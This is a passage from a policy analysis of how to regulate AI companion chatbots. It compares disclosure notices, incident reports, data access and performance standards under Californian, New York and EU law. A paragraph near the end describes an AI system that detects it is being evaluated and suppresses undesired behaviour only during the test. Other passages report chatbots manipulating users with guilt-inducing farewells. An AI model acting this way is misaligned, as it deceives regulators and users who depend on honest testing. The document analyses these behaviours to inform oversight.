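- **Notices to users.** The chatbot tells people that it is a machine, or that they have been talking for a long time. This is meant to change what they believe or do during the conversation.
- **Published documents and incident reports.** The company describes its safeguards or counts its failures. This is meant to let outsiders compare companies and put pressure on the worst ones.
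- **Access to data.** A regulator or researcher examines records that the company does not publish. This is meant to check the company's account and answer questions it did not ask.

A notice achieves nothing if users ignore it, but an incident report can prompt an investigation that protects people who never read the report. Evidence that notices are ineffective therefore doesn't show that incident reports or access requirements are ineffective.

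### What the laws require

| Law | Covers | Main information duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Notices to some users; published crisis protocol; annual report | In force since January 2026; reports start in July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots used by children | Periodic notices; published child safety policy | Signed; these duties start in July 2027 |
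| New York companion law | AI companions | Notice at the start and at least every three hours | In force since November 2025 |
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots | Notice before use and again after seven days away | In force since May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Notice by the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the system is AI | Applies from August 2026 |
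| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets stricter disclosure rules for minors than for adults. A company has to tell adults that a companion chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

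Earlier drafts required more. A version under consideration in March 2025 extended the three-hour reminder to users of all ages, and a California Legislature committee analysis describes one that required regular audits by independent third parties.

California is already replacing its rules for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law commemorates Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the three-hour reminder and, from 1 July 2027, requires periodic notices in language suited to a child. The deletion has no specified date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year. California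 would then require no reminders for minors for six months.

New York's rule in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) applies to every user of an AI companion, whether or not anyone is confused, although the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The AI companion law also requires a referral to crisis services when the chatbot detects suicidal thoughts, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701*. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, and the New York State Senate says that any fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

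Article 50 is closer to California's rule for adults. It exempts systems that are obviously artificial to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and it doesn't require reminders later in the conversation. Utah's law covers only mental health chatbots. Transparency Coalition's *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids* describes the law's seven-day rule.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a broader range of models but do little to address the harms discussed here. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Thousands of people separately becoming dependent on a chatbot would not ordinarily qualify. New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.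 That act is also aimed mainly at large-scale disasters.

The companion laws may not cover the chatbots that most people use for emotional support. JCOTS cites a British government survey in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a product marketed for companionship. SB 243 defines a companion by its capabilities, so it could cover a general assistant, but JCOTS reports concern that its exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots.

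### Experiments with AI labels

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the argument came from an AI model, that it came from a human policy expert, or nothing about its source. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although the great majority of participants who saw one believed it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labels also made no difference to the effect of flattering advice.

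This is good evidence that a label does not protect people from persuasion, at least in short encounters. It isn't evidence that people ignored the label. A reader could notice it and still reasonably change their mind, because an argument can be sound even if a machine wrote it. Neither study tested whether a label affects someone who has been confiding in the same AI companion for six months.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a permanent disclaimer about a chatbot's mistakes that reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

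### Reminding people of what they already know

New York's reminders are meant to inform users and also to interrupt the process of becoming attached to an AI, according to reasoning quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). The interruption could work on someone who knows they are talking to an AI but has stopped thinking about it.

Most users of these products probably know they are talking to a machine. For more than a year, the research institute Data & Society interviewed chatbot users, therapists, developers and others about using chatbots for emotional support. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that participants overall "were not confused about the nature of chatbots" and found comfort in them anyway. Oduro concludes that notices are not the most effective way to reduce isolation or harm.

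Interviews are a good way to learn why people confide in a machine, but they can't show what share of all users are mistaken about it. Oduro gives no figures, and young children or people in a psychotic episode may differ from the participants.

Two researchers go further and argue that reminders may hurt people. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo, published in February 2026. Their argument has several steps:

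1. Studies find that people in relationships with chatbots know that their companion isn't human and become strongly attached regardless.
2. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, since it will not judge them or gossip about them.
3. Confiding increases closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.
4. Some users already feel sad that their companion is not a person. Reminding an isolated user of this may make them feel more alone.

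They also fear that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own "reality". They point to such a wish in the final message of a young person who died by suicide.

The first step has the best support, and it alone is reason to doubt that reminders will do much to reduce attachment. The third is more speculative. People may confide in a chatbot because they know it won't gossip, but hearing this again need not make them confide more. The fourth is plausible, and a trial could detect this kind of harm, but an opinion paper can't show how often it happens. The young person's case shows that the wish exists, but not that a reminder caused it. According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

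Recommendations on when to show disclosures conflict. Oduro wants them during emotionally heavy exchanges, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder that the chatbot is not human may do the most damage then. The disagreement is partly about content. Oduro's disclosures would explain the chatbot's limitations, its mental health risks and the signs of dependence. That is more useful to a distressed person than another reminder that the chatbot is not human, but it is a lot to read in a crisis.

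Many users will never see a three-hour reminder. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes ten times a day spends over three hours on it without having a continuous three-hour conversation. Two Virginia bills that lawmakers held over for study would have required a pop-up every 30 minutes, and JCOTS suggests a break reminder every two hours. A shorter interval would reach more people but also interrupt more harmless conversations.

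### Correcting a belief is not the same as reducing a harm

The finding that users already know they are talking to AI rules out one way in which a notice might help. It doesn't rule out the others. In an invented example, 3% of an app's users think that a person is writing the replies. Of those users, 4% become dependent, and a notice that corrects their mistake halves that rate. The reduction across all users is:

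0.03 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points

Now suppose that a second notice corrects nobody's belief but makes people pause, which lowers dependence among all users from 4% to 3.6%. This reduction of 0.4 percentage points is nearly seven times as large as the first notice's, but the second notice would look useless in a survey of what users believe.

A notice could correct every mistaken belief and still fail as a safeguard if it left isolated users more distressed. An evaluator therefore has to measure beliefs and harms separately.

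The standard notice also leaves some false beliefs uncorrected. In Moore and colleagues' logs, for example, the chatbots often presented themselves as sentient. A user who believes that ChatGPT is a conscious machine will agree that it is not human, so New York's notice does not address that belief, and SB 243's statement that the chatbot is "artificially generated" barely does.

A single notice at the start still has a purpose, because people may have a right to know whether they are talking to a person, even if knowing doesn't change what they do. That right and the small burden of a single notice justify the rules in SB 243 and Article 50, which apply where someone might mistake an AI for a person. Repeated notices to people who already know they are talking to an AI need a different justification, because they interrupt users in order to change their behaviour.

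### The case for requiring information

The argument for reports and access, which JCOTS makes at length, is much stronger than the argument for reminders. JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence that particular chatbot features generally cause emotional harm. It attributes this to products changing faster than researchers can study them and companies holding the data researchers would need, two problems that make each other worse. Conclusive evidence is therefore hard to produce under current arrangements, which weakens the case for waiting for it.

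JCOTS uses social media as its main example. It says that companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and that hard data on safety reached the public slowly, through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. Even so, research on whether social media harms mental health remains unsettled. JCOTS concludes that chatbot laws should require disclosure from the start, so that legislators can revise the laws as evidence comes in.

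JCOTS suggests that companies file risk assessments with the state's behavioural health department, report adverse incidents, and submit annual summaries of users' complaints. After one year, the commission would review the quality of this information. JCOTS also recommends rules on product design, so it does not treat disclosure as sufficient.

This argument fits the evidence on chatbots well, because the public's knowledge of how common dangerous conversations are comes largely from estimates that companies chose to publish. A reporting duty would require companies to disclose this information whether or not they wanted to. Legislators could also impose such a duty without knowing in advance which safeguards work, which is an advantage because few have been tested in trials.

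Some people who are wary of regulation also support transparency requirements. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, says in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that rules should focus on transparency, targeted safeguards and help for parents. It opposes banning minors or checking every user's age, because bans would cut young people off from useful support and age checks would threaten adults' privacy. It favours labels on paid content, public funding for research, and crisis protocols with annual reports like those in SB 243.

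ITIF rejects the most common transparency rule. It thinks companies should decide whether to show break reminders, and it expects people to click through warning labels without reading them, as most do with cookie banners. That prediction is reasonable, but it does not distinguish a warning about health risks from a statement that the chatbot is AI. A short factual statement is easier for a child to understand than a list of risks.

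### What a required report can leave out

SB 243's annual report reveals little about how a chatbot affects its users. It must contain the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year, its protocols for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and its protocols for preventing harmful replies about suicide. The number of referrals does not show whether the chatbot made anyone more or less suicidal, although ITIF describes the requirement as reporting on "the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation".

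The count can't be used to compare companies either. Here are two invented apps, each of which shows a referral to a given user at most once a year:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users who express suicidal thoughts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Of those, users who get a referral | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Other users who get one by mistake | 9,900 | 990 |
| Referrals in the annual report | 18,900 | 4,990 |
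| Suicidal users who get no referral | 1,000 | 6,000 |

The two apps have equal numbers of suicidal users, but App B misses six times as many of them as App A does. A journalist who saw only the reported figures might conclude that App A has almost four times as many suicidal users as App B. The comparison would be even more misleading if the apps had different numbers of users overall.

SB 243 also tells companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define the phrase. A company could satisfy the requirement with a classifier whose error rates clinicians have checked, or might try to satisfy it with a list of keywords from a published article. A questionnaire that works in a clinic would not automatically be valid for chat logs.

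The law states that the annual report "shall include only" the referral count and the protocols, so even if a company measured suicidal ideation well, the state would see neither the measurement nor its error rate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also notes that companies may have to analyse and keep sensitive mental health information to detect suicidal users, which could conflict with their privacy duties.

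Companies' voluntary publications have similar weaknesses. OpenAI could present its estimate of heightened attachment as a tiny share of messages or as more than a million people, and each would leave a different impression. Accurate figures can also mislead someone who compares them, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's prevalence estimates use different units, and OpenAI's own test scores shifted when the test changed.

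Better rules could fix part of this. Oduro wants standard reports that include false positives, false negatives and the time it takes to hand a user over to human help. Adding the number of users would make App A and App B comparable. But a standard form would not make the figures valid, because every company could use the same poor classifier and send the state misleading numbers.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for harm. One of the Virginia bills, SB 796, would have made companies report, within 15 days, any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot. A company that never followed up on its users would know of few such cases to report. The other bill, HB 635, would have required companies to publish the findings of their safety tests. Companies would find it harder to avoid that duty by not looking for harm, but they could still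 choose easy tests.

Incident reports can prompt an investigation but cannot provide the causal evidence JCOTS wants. Researchers would learn more about causes if companies also had to disclose when they changed a model or safeguard, which users got the change first, and what happened to complaints and crisis referrals afterwards.

### Access for regulators and researchers

None of the laws in the table gives independent researchers a right to examine chatbot conversations. SB 1119 comes closest to outside scrutiny by giving auditors access to a company's documentation, but it keeps the full audit reports confidential. The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines. The Act covers a chatbot only if it counts as one of those services or is part of one.

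Regulators can sometimes use existing powers to get safety information from companies. JCOTS describes an inquiry that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened in September 2025. The commission ordered Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI's developer and others to explain how they had evaluated the safety of companion chatbots. Such an inquiry can get answers that a company would not publish, but it is a single request and does not provide a continuing record.

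Access is also useful only if the people who have it are competent to use it. JCOTS says that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, and that state attorneys general are often short of staff and money. A regulator who receives a classifier's results but has no means to check a sample of the conversations knows little more than a member of the public who reads the company's announcement.

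### What nobody has evaluated yet

Most of the reporting duties are too new to judge. Companies' first SB 243 reports are not due until July 2027, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. JCOTS's proposed one-year review would be a useful model for other states, but it would assess the quality of the information, not whether users were safer. To find that out, researchers would have to check whether companies changed their products after reporting and whether harm to users then fell.

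Notices have been in force for longer, and testing them would not require an exemption from the law. New York sets the maximum time between notices and specifies the fact they must state, but companies may add to the message or show it more often. A company could randomly assign users there to see either the required notice alone or one that also suggests contacting a friend, and to see it every hour or every three hours. It should enrol people who already have conversations of more than three hours, since few others would see the three-hourly notice. Asking participants about loneliness and distress soon after a notice, and about dependence a few months later, would test both New York's reasoning and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning.

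## Requiring a measured result, compared with requiring disclosure

A company can comply with a disclosure law even if its chatbot does badly on a test, as long as it reports the result. A performance standard requires the chatbot to reach a set result on a specified test, so the company has to change a chatbot that fails or take it off the market. Justifying a performance standard takes more evidence than justifying a reporting duty, because someone has to show that passing the test makes users safer.

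### A sample rule on emotional reliance

A rule built on a behavioural measure has to specify the test, who runs it, which version is tested, the threshold, the permitted error and the consequence of failing. If the law leaves one of these open, companies will settle it in their favour. A company could submit the bare model for testing, then sell an app in which it has given the model hidden instructions to act jealous.

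Under the hypothetical rule in the table, a conversation counts as a violation if the chatbot makes the user feel guilty for leaving, discourages contact with other people, or claims to be the only one who understands the user.

| Element | Sample rule | What current evidence supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1,000 conversations of up to 30 turns with simulated adults who say goodbye, mention friends or ask for comfort | Audits with simulated users are cheap and find differences between chatbots | Proof that violations lead to dependence; tests for teenagers and for months of use |
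| Who runs it | A laboratory that the regulator chooses and companies fund through a fee | OpenAI's scores for the same model shifted when its test changed | Evidence that two laboratories would get the same result |
| Version | The consumer app, with its memory and hidden instructions, before release and after every change of model | OpenAI's failure rate on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5% between two models | How much smaller changes matter |
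| Threshold | Violations in no more than 5% of conversations | Nothing supports this number | A known link between the violation rate and harm |
| Permitted error | The app passes only if the test rules out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence; clinicians check every conversation the judge flags | The statistics are standard | Good agreement between clinicians about emotional reliance |
| Consequence | Three months to fix the fault, then no new users until the app passes | Sudden changes can distress attached users, which is a reason not to cut off existing ones | A trial of any method of withdrawing a companion |

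The threshold has the least support. Nobody has measured how the risk of dependence changes as violations become more common, and the relationship may not be simple. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a moderately warm setting produced the most attachment, so a cap on warmth could bring an off-puttingly warm companion down to that setting.

A regulator could still defend a limit by arguing that apps shouldn't make people feel guilty for leaving, whether or not the tactic works. That argument would justify the rule as protection against manipulation, but it wouldn't show that the rule prevents dependence.

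### How a test can fail the wrong chatbot

Under the sample rule, an app can have at most 39 violations in 1,000 conversations. Its chance of passing depends on its true rate:

| True violation rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 96% |
| 4% | 48% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 6% | Under 1% |

An app with a true rate of 4% is within the limit but would fail about half the time. Such mistakes would be less common with a longer test. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, but ten conversations with the same simulated user will tend to go the same way, which makes the test less precise.

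The rule also has to limit retakes. An app with a true rate of 5% has only a 6% chance of passing a single test, but if the company could run the test ten times and submit its best result, the app would pass about 46% of the time.

Errors by the judge can matter even more. An app with no violations would fail if the judge wrongly flagged 5% of conversations. Google DeepMind's judge wrongly flagged clear-cut replies at roughly that rate. The sample rule therefore has clinicians check the flagged conversations. They would also have to read some of the unflagged ones to estimate how many violations the judge misses.

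### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU already has a rule about results, but it does not specify a test. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break Article 5's ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company puts the AI system on the market or into service, or someone uses it.
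2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the techniques to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. Chat logs and audits can provide evidence for the second condition, and experiments with people can provide it for the third. The evidence is weakest for the fourth, which concerns what happens in people's lives.

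Under the guidelines, a regulator does not have to show that the effects have already happened, and it can rely on existing scientific knowledge as well as information about the system's impact in real life. It therefore would not need a new trial of each chatbot. The standard would still be hard to meet for the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied, because nobody has shown that they cause significant harm.

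In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) argues that proving purposeful manipulation requires proof of intent. The guidelines, however, cover a chatbot that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended it to. They exempt incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate precautions against significant harm. Behavioural tests could matter here, because a company whose own audit had found the problem could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. The guidelines do not bind courts, so the question of intent is not fully settled.

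Whether harm is "significant" depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission includes psychological harm and acknowledges that it is difficult to measure. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, but the example also includes suicidal behaviour, so it is unclear whether dependence alone would count as significant harm.

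A Sciences Po law clinic working with BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objects that the threshold in effect permits any manipulation that falls below it. The clinic wants the Act to recognise psychological damage from dependency without requiring physical harm. It also notes that a separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers age, disability and social or economic situation, but not loneliness or grief. Lowering the threshold would make cases easier to bring, but the validity of dependence measures would matter more because a regulator could no longer point to an obvious injury.

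Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office handles chatbots from companies that also make the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities usually handle the others, such as companion apps built on another company's model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this system "highly fragmented and decentralized". Under it, two authorities could apply different tests to similar apps unless they agree on a method.

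The European Commission has no plans to change the ban yet. Most of the member states it consulted for its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) saw no need for an amendment and noted how little data they had. The Commission promised to monitor AI companions closely and collect more evidence. It also searched a database of 3,791 AI incidents, but the database relies mostly on media reports and gives only short summaries. It can show that a kind of harm exists, but it will miss people who gradually become dependent and never appear in the news.

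### The EU code and Google DeepMind's threshold

The EU also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how companies can comply. The code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including multi-turn manipulation that people cannot reasonably detect. According to Goutbeek, the code's wording focuses on people who use AI to manipulate others, and should make clear that it also covers a chatbot that manipulates its own user.

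Goutbeek also points out a larger gap. The code's obligations apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, but people became intensely attached to older and much weaker models. The obligations might not apply at all to a companion app that runs on a small model.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that, for models the rules do cover, the AI Office can demand access for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers would let a regulator run its own manipulation test instead of relying on the company's.

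King describes an "exploratory" critical capability level that Google DeepMind has set itself for manipulation. It is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Unlike the sample rule, this threshold concerns what a model could do if misused, so an ordinary companion chatbot that regularly makes lonely users feel guilty might never reach it.

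King's announcement gives no number for the level, and choosing one would be difficult. Whether a model met a limit on the odds ratio, for example, would depend on what the comparison group read. In the company's experiments, the model would have exceeded a limit of 2 for strengthening beliefs on finance but not on health, mainly because the health cards persuaded more people than the finance cards. A law that used this measure would also have to specify the comparison material, or companies could improve their scores by writing more persuasive cards.

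### Independent audits and ratings

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law resembles California's SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophes, so the audits may reveal little about dependence. An audit works as a performance standard only if the auditor has a required result to check. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own plan could approve a chatbot that harms people in ways the plan allows.

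Goutbeek proposes independent ratings modelled on Euro NCAP, which began crash-testing cars in 1997 and publishes the results as stars. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but when the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. The industry had said there was little room for further improvement, but later cars disproved this.

A similar body for AI companions would test the products as consumers encounter them, update its methods and publish comparisons. Goutbeek wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to bar companies from obstructing these tests and require them to show users their ratings. A consumer group, the AI Office or a few member states could start testing before any new law passes.

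Euro NCAP also has evidence that chatbot tests lack of criterion validity, meaning that its scores correspond to an outcome outside the laboratory. Goutbeek cites a 2010 study in which five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries in real crashes than two-star cars. The study appeared 13 years after the first ratings, so a rating scheme can start before anyone has validated it in this way. But engineers already had good reason to think that a car that crushes a dummy would injure a driver. The link between a chatbot's reply to a simulated user and a real person's dependence is much less certain.

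Chatbot buyers may also respond to ratings differently from car buyers, who rarely want a less safe product. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, 54.6% of people preferred to keep the sycophantic version, so some users could take a poor score for flattery as a recommendation. Ratings are more likely to influence parents, schools and employers, who choose products for others. A rating could also go out of date suddenly, because a company can change a chatbot remotely, so each score should apply to a named version and expire when that version changes.

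### Approval before sale, and recall afterwards

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) proposes treating AI companions more like drugs and medical devices. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, the company would have to report harms and changes in use, and a regulator could order a recall.

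Audits can provide some evidence about guardrails, but showing that a companion doesn't displace relationships takes a trial. Say that a company has to rule out a loss of half an hour a week with friends and family, and that weekly hours vary between people with a standard deviation of five, as in the earlier example of the jealous companion. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of success requires:

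n = 2 × 7.84 / (0.5 / 5)² = 1,568 people in each group

A large company could afford this, but many small ones could not. The choice of comparison group could also determine whether the product passed.

Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool because many companions are already on sale. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because companies know that a regulator could otherwise order one. A developer could recall a companion through a software update, as carmakers now do for some faults. Bernstein argues that proposals to ban companions for minors amount to recalls, because a company could bring back a redesigned product.

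That is a fair answer to people who fear a permanent ban, but Bernstein acknowledges that even a new version can greatly distress people attached to a companion. A recall order should therefore specify notice, support and a way to keep old conversations, unless the danger is immediate.

The brief is less convincing on the evidence of harm. It says that AI companions accelerate the loneliness crisis, but the Replika trial found no significant difference in loneliness between people who used Replika and those who played word games, and much of the evidence about heavy use is correlational. Bernstein also argues that reporting would not be a great burden because companies already collect the data. They do collect hours of use, but few know whether their users sleep less or have lost friends.

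### A general duty of care

A duty of care is the most flexible of these proposals. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) argues that providers of AI companions should take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. It reasons that detailed rules target separate risks, while the underlying problem is the power companies gain when people rely emotionally on their products.

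Researchers compared laws in Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's own safety measures. They found Australia's approach the most balanced, but warned that compliance could become a formality. Australia's industry-drafted code requires companies to assess the risk of harmful output, then check users' ages or add safeguards depending on the result. The regulator can impose penalties of up to AUD 49.9 million. One of the researchers has an honorary advisory role with that regulator.

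Under a general duty, a test result would be evidence but wouldn't by itself decide whether a company had complied. A court could ask why the company ignored a cheap test that other developers used, or why it did nothing after a bad score. A good score would help the company's defence. Companies would therefore gain less from gaming the test, and legislators wouldn't need a perfect measure before acting.

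The drawback is that a company might not learn what counts as reasonable until someone is harmed and takes it to court. Fraser and colleagues expect companies to press for specific instructions. They say such pressure turned Britain's planned duty for online platforms into fairly specific rules, with protection from liability for platforms that follow them. Fraser and colleagues would keep specific rules for known risks, but following those rules would not satisfy the whole duty.

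Goutbeek's version is more concrete. It would require monitoring of outcomes, plans for closing a companion down, and clinical expertise in design, and it would ban emotionally manipulative ways of retaining users. It would also apply to general assistants that people use for emotional support.

### How the two kinds of rule compare

| | Performance standard | Transparency requirement |
|---|---|---|
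| Evidence needed beforehand | A valid test and a reason for the threshold | A reason to want the information |
| Cost | Repeated testing, and redesign after a failure | Collecting and publishing data; more if outsiders examine private conversations |
| Speed | Slow to develop, but changes a failing product directly | Quick to introduce, but protects people only if someone acts on the information |
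| Ease of enforcement | Clear result, though companies may dispute the method or the version | Easy to see whether a report arrived, hard to see whether it is accurate |
| Resistance to gaming | Poor if the test is fixed and public; better with secret profiles and surprise tests | Poor if companies choose their own definitions and classifiers |
| Effect on small firms | Heavy, unless fees depend on revenue or a public body pays | Usually lighter, though handling sensitive data still costs money |
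| Fit with fast-changing models | Poor if the law fixes the test; better if a regulator can update it | Good, but changes in definitions can break trends |

A performance standard is more attractive when the test is cheap to run and the required change would do little harm if the theory behind it is wrong. Removing guilt-inducing farewells meets both conditions. Taking a companion away from adults who already depend on it would require much better evidence, because it meets neither condition.

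### When a compulsory test fixes the wrong target

A law that banned only guilt-inducing farewells could make matters worse. Take an app that answers 40% of goodbyes with "Please don't leave, I need you!" To comply, the company switches to hinting at something the user will miss. Using the increases over an ordinary farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment:

Before: 0.40 × (0.93 − 0.23) = 0.28 extra messages per goodbye

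After: 0.40 × (3.60 − 0.23) ≈ 1.35 extra messages per goodbye

The app now passes, yet it retains users almost five times as effectively. Users would probably also complain less, since the hint did not significantly raise their intention to quit. A broader ban on manipulative farewells would close this loophole, but companies could find tactics that no experiment has tested.

Once a test is compulsory, companies also have reason to oppose replacing it. They will have trained their models on it and may have advertised their scores, so a better test would cost them money. If passing protects them from lawsuits, they have even less reason to look for harms the test leaves out. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving the test an expiry date and letting a regulator replace it without a new law.

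A model might also behave well only while someone is testing it. The Commission's guidelines describe an AI system that recognises an evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. They treat this as a deceptive technique that the EU may prohibit if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could look for this behaviour by comparing an app's test score with its replies to similar messages in real conversations, used with consent or anonymised.

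### What waiting costs

Perfect measures may never exist, and people are using the products now. Bernstein writes that "delay is not a neutral choice", because it makes everyone who uses a companion part of an uncontrolled test. Users also grow more attached over time, which makes later changes more painful.

Some evidence is missing because existing rules make it harder to collect. Goutbeek notes that researchers in the EU studying a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to register it and get it approved as a medical device, even though the same patients can already use it at home. Goutbeek would exempt such research, which would help regulators whether they prefer to require a measured result or disclosure.

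These are strong reasons to act before the evidence is complete, but they don't justify every rule. A rule that pushes distressed people away from a chatbot they would have confided in can also do harm. Regulators could first introduce a new standard in some regions or for a random share of users, then compare outcomes for people who are and aren't covered by it.

### Using reports to build a standard

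Disclosure can supply the evidence needed to set a performance standard. A regulator could start by making every large provider run the same test and publish its score, with no pass mark. Researchers could then check whether users of low-scoring chatbots become more dependent over the following months, allowing for how lonely or ill they were at the start. If they do, the regulator would have some basis for choosing a pass mark. Otherwise, it would know not to require providers to pass that test.

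The reports also need a validated measure, because otherwise their numbers are not comparable. Here are two invented companies that report the share of users their classifiers flag for emotional dependence. Independent reviewers have measured both classifiers' error rates on the same set of conversations:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
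| Specificity | 99.85% | 99.95% |
| Corrected estimate | 0.17% | 0.17% |

Company A appears to have 50% more dependent users, but the whole difference comes from false alarms. Researchers use the same correction for surveys, and it works only if both companies define dependence the same way and the reviewers' labels are accurate.

Developers can share measures without waiting for a law. Google DeepMind has published the materials for its manipulation experiments, so other companies and researchers can repeat the experiments on other models. King says the company will also share findings and take feedback through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but if only developers choose them, the measures may cover the harms developers find easiest to fix. Clinicians, users and independent researchers should therefore help decide what counts as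 harm in the common test.

Regulators also need a deadline for moving from requiring reports to setting a standard, or companies could go on publishing poor scores indefinitely. Regulators could publish in advance what evidence would lead them to set a threshold, such as two independent studies in which the score predicts impairment, as assessed by clinicians who have not seen the score.
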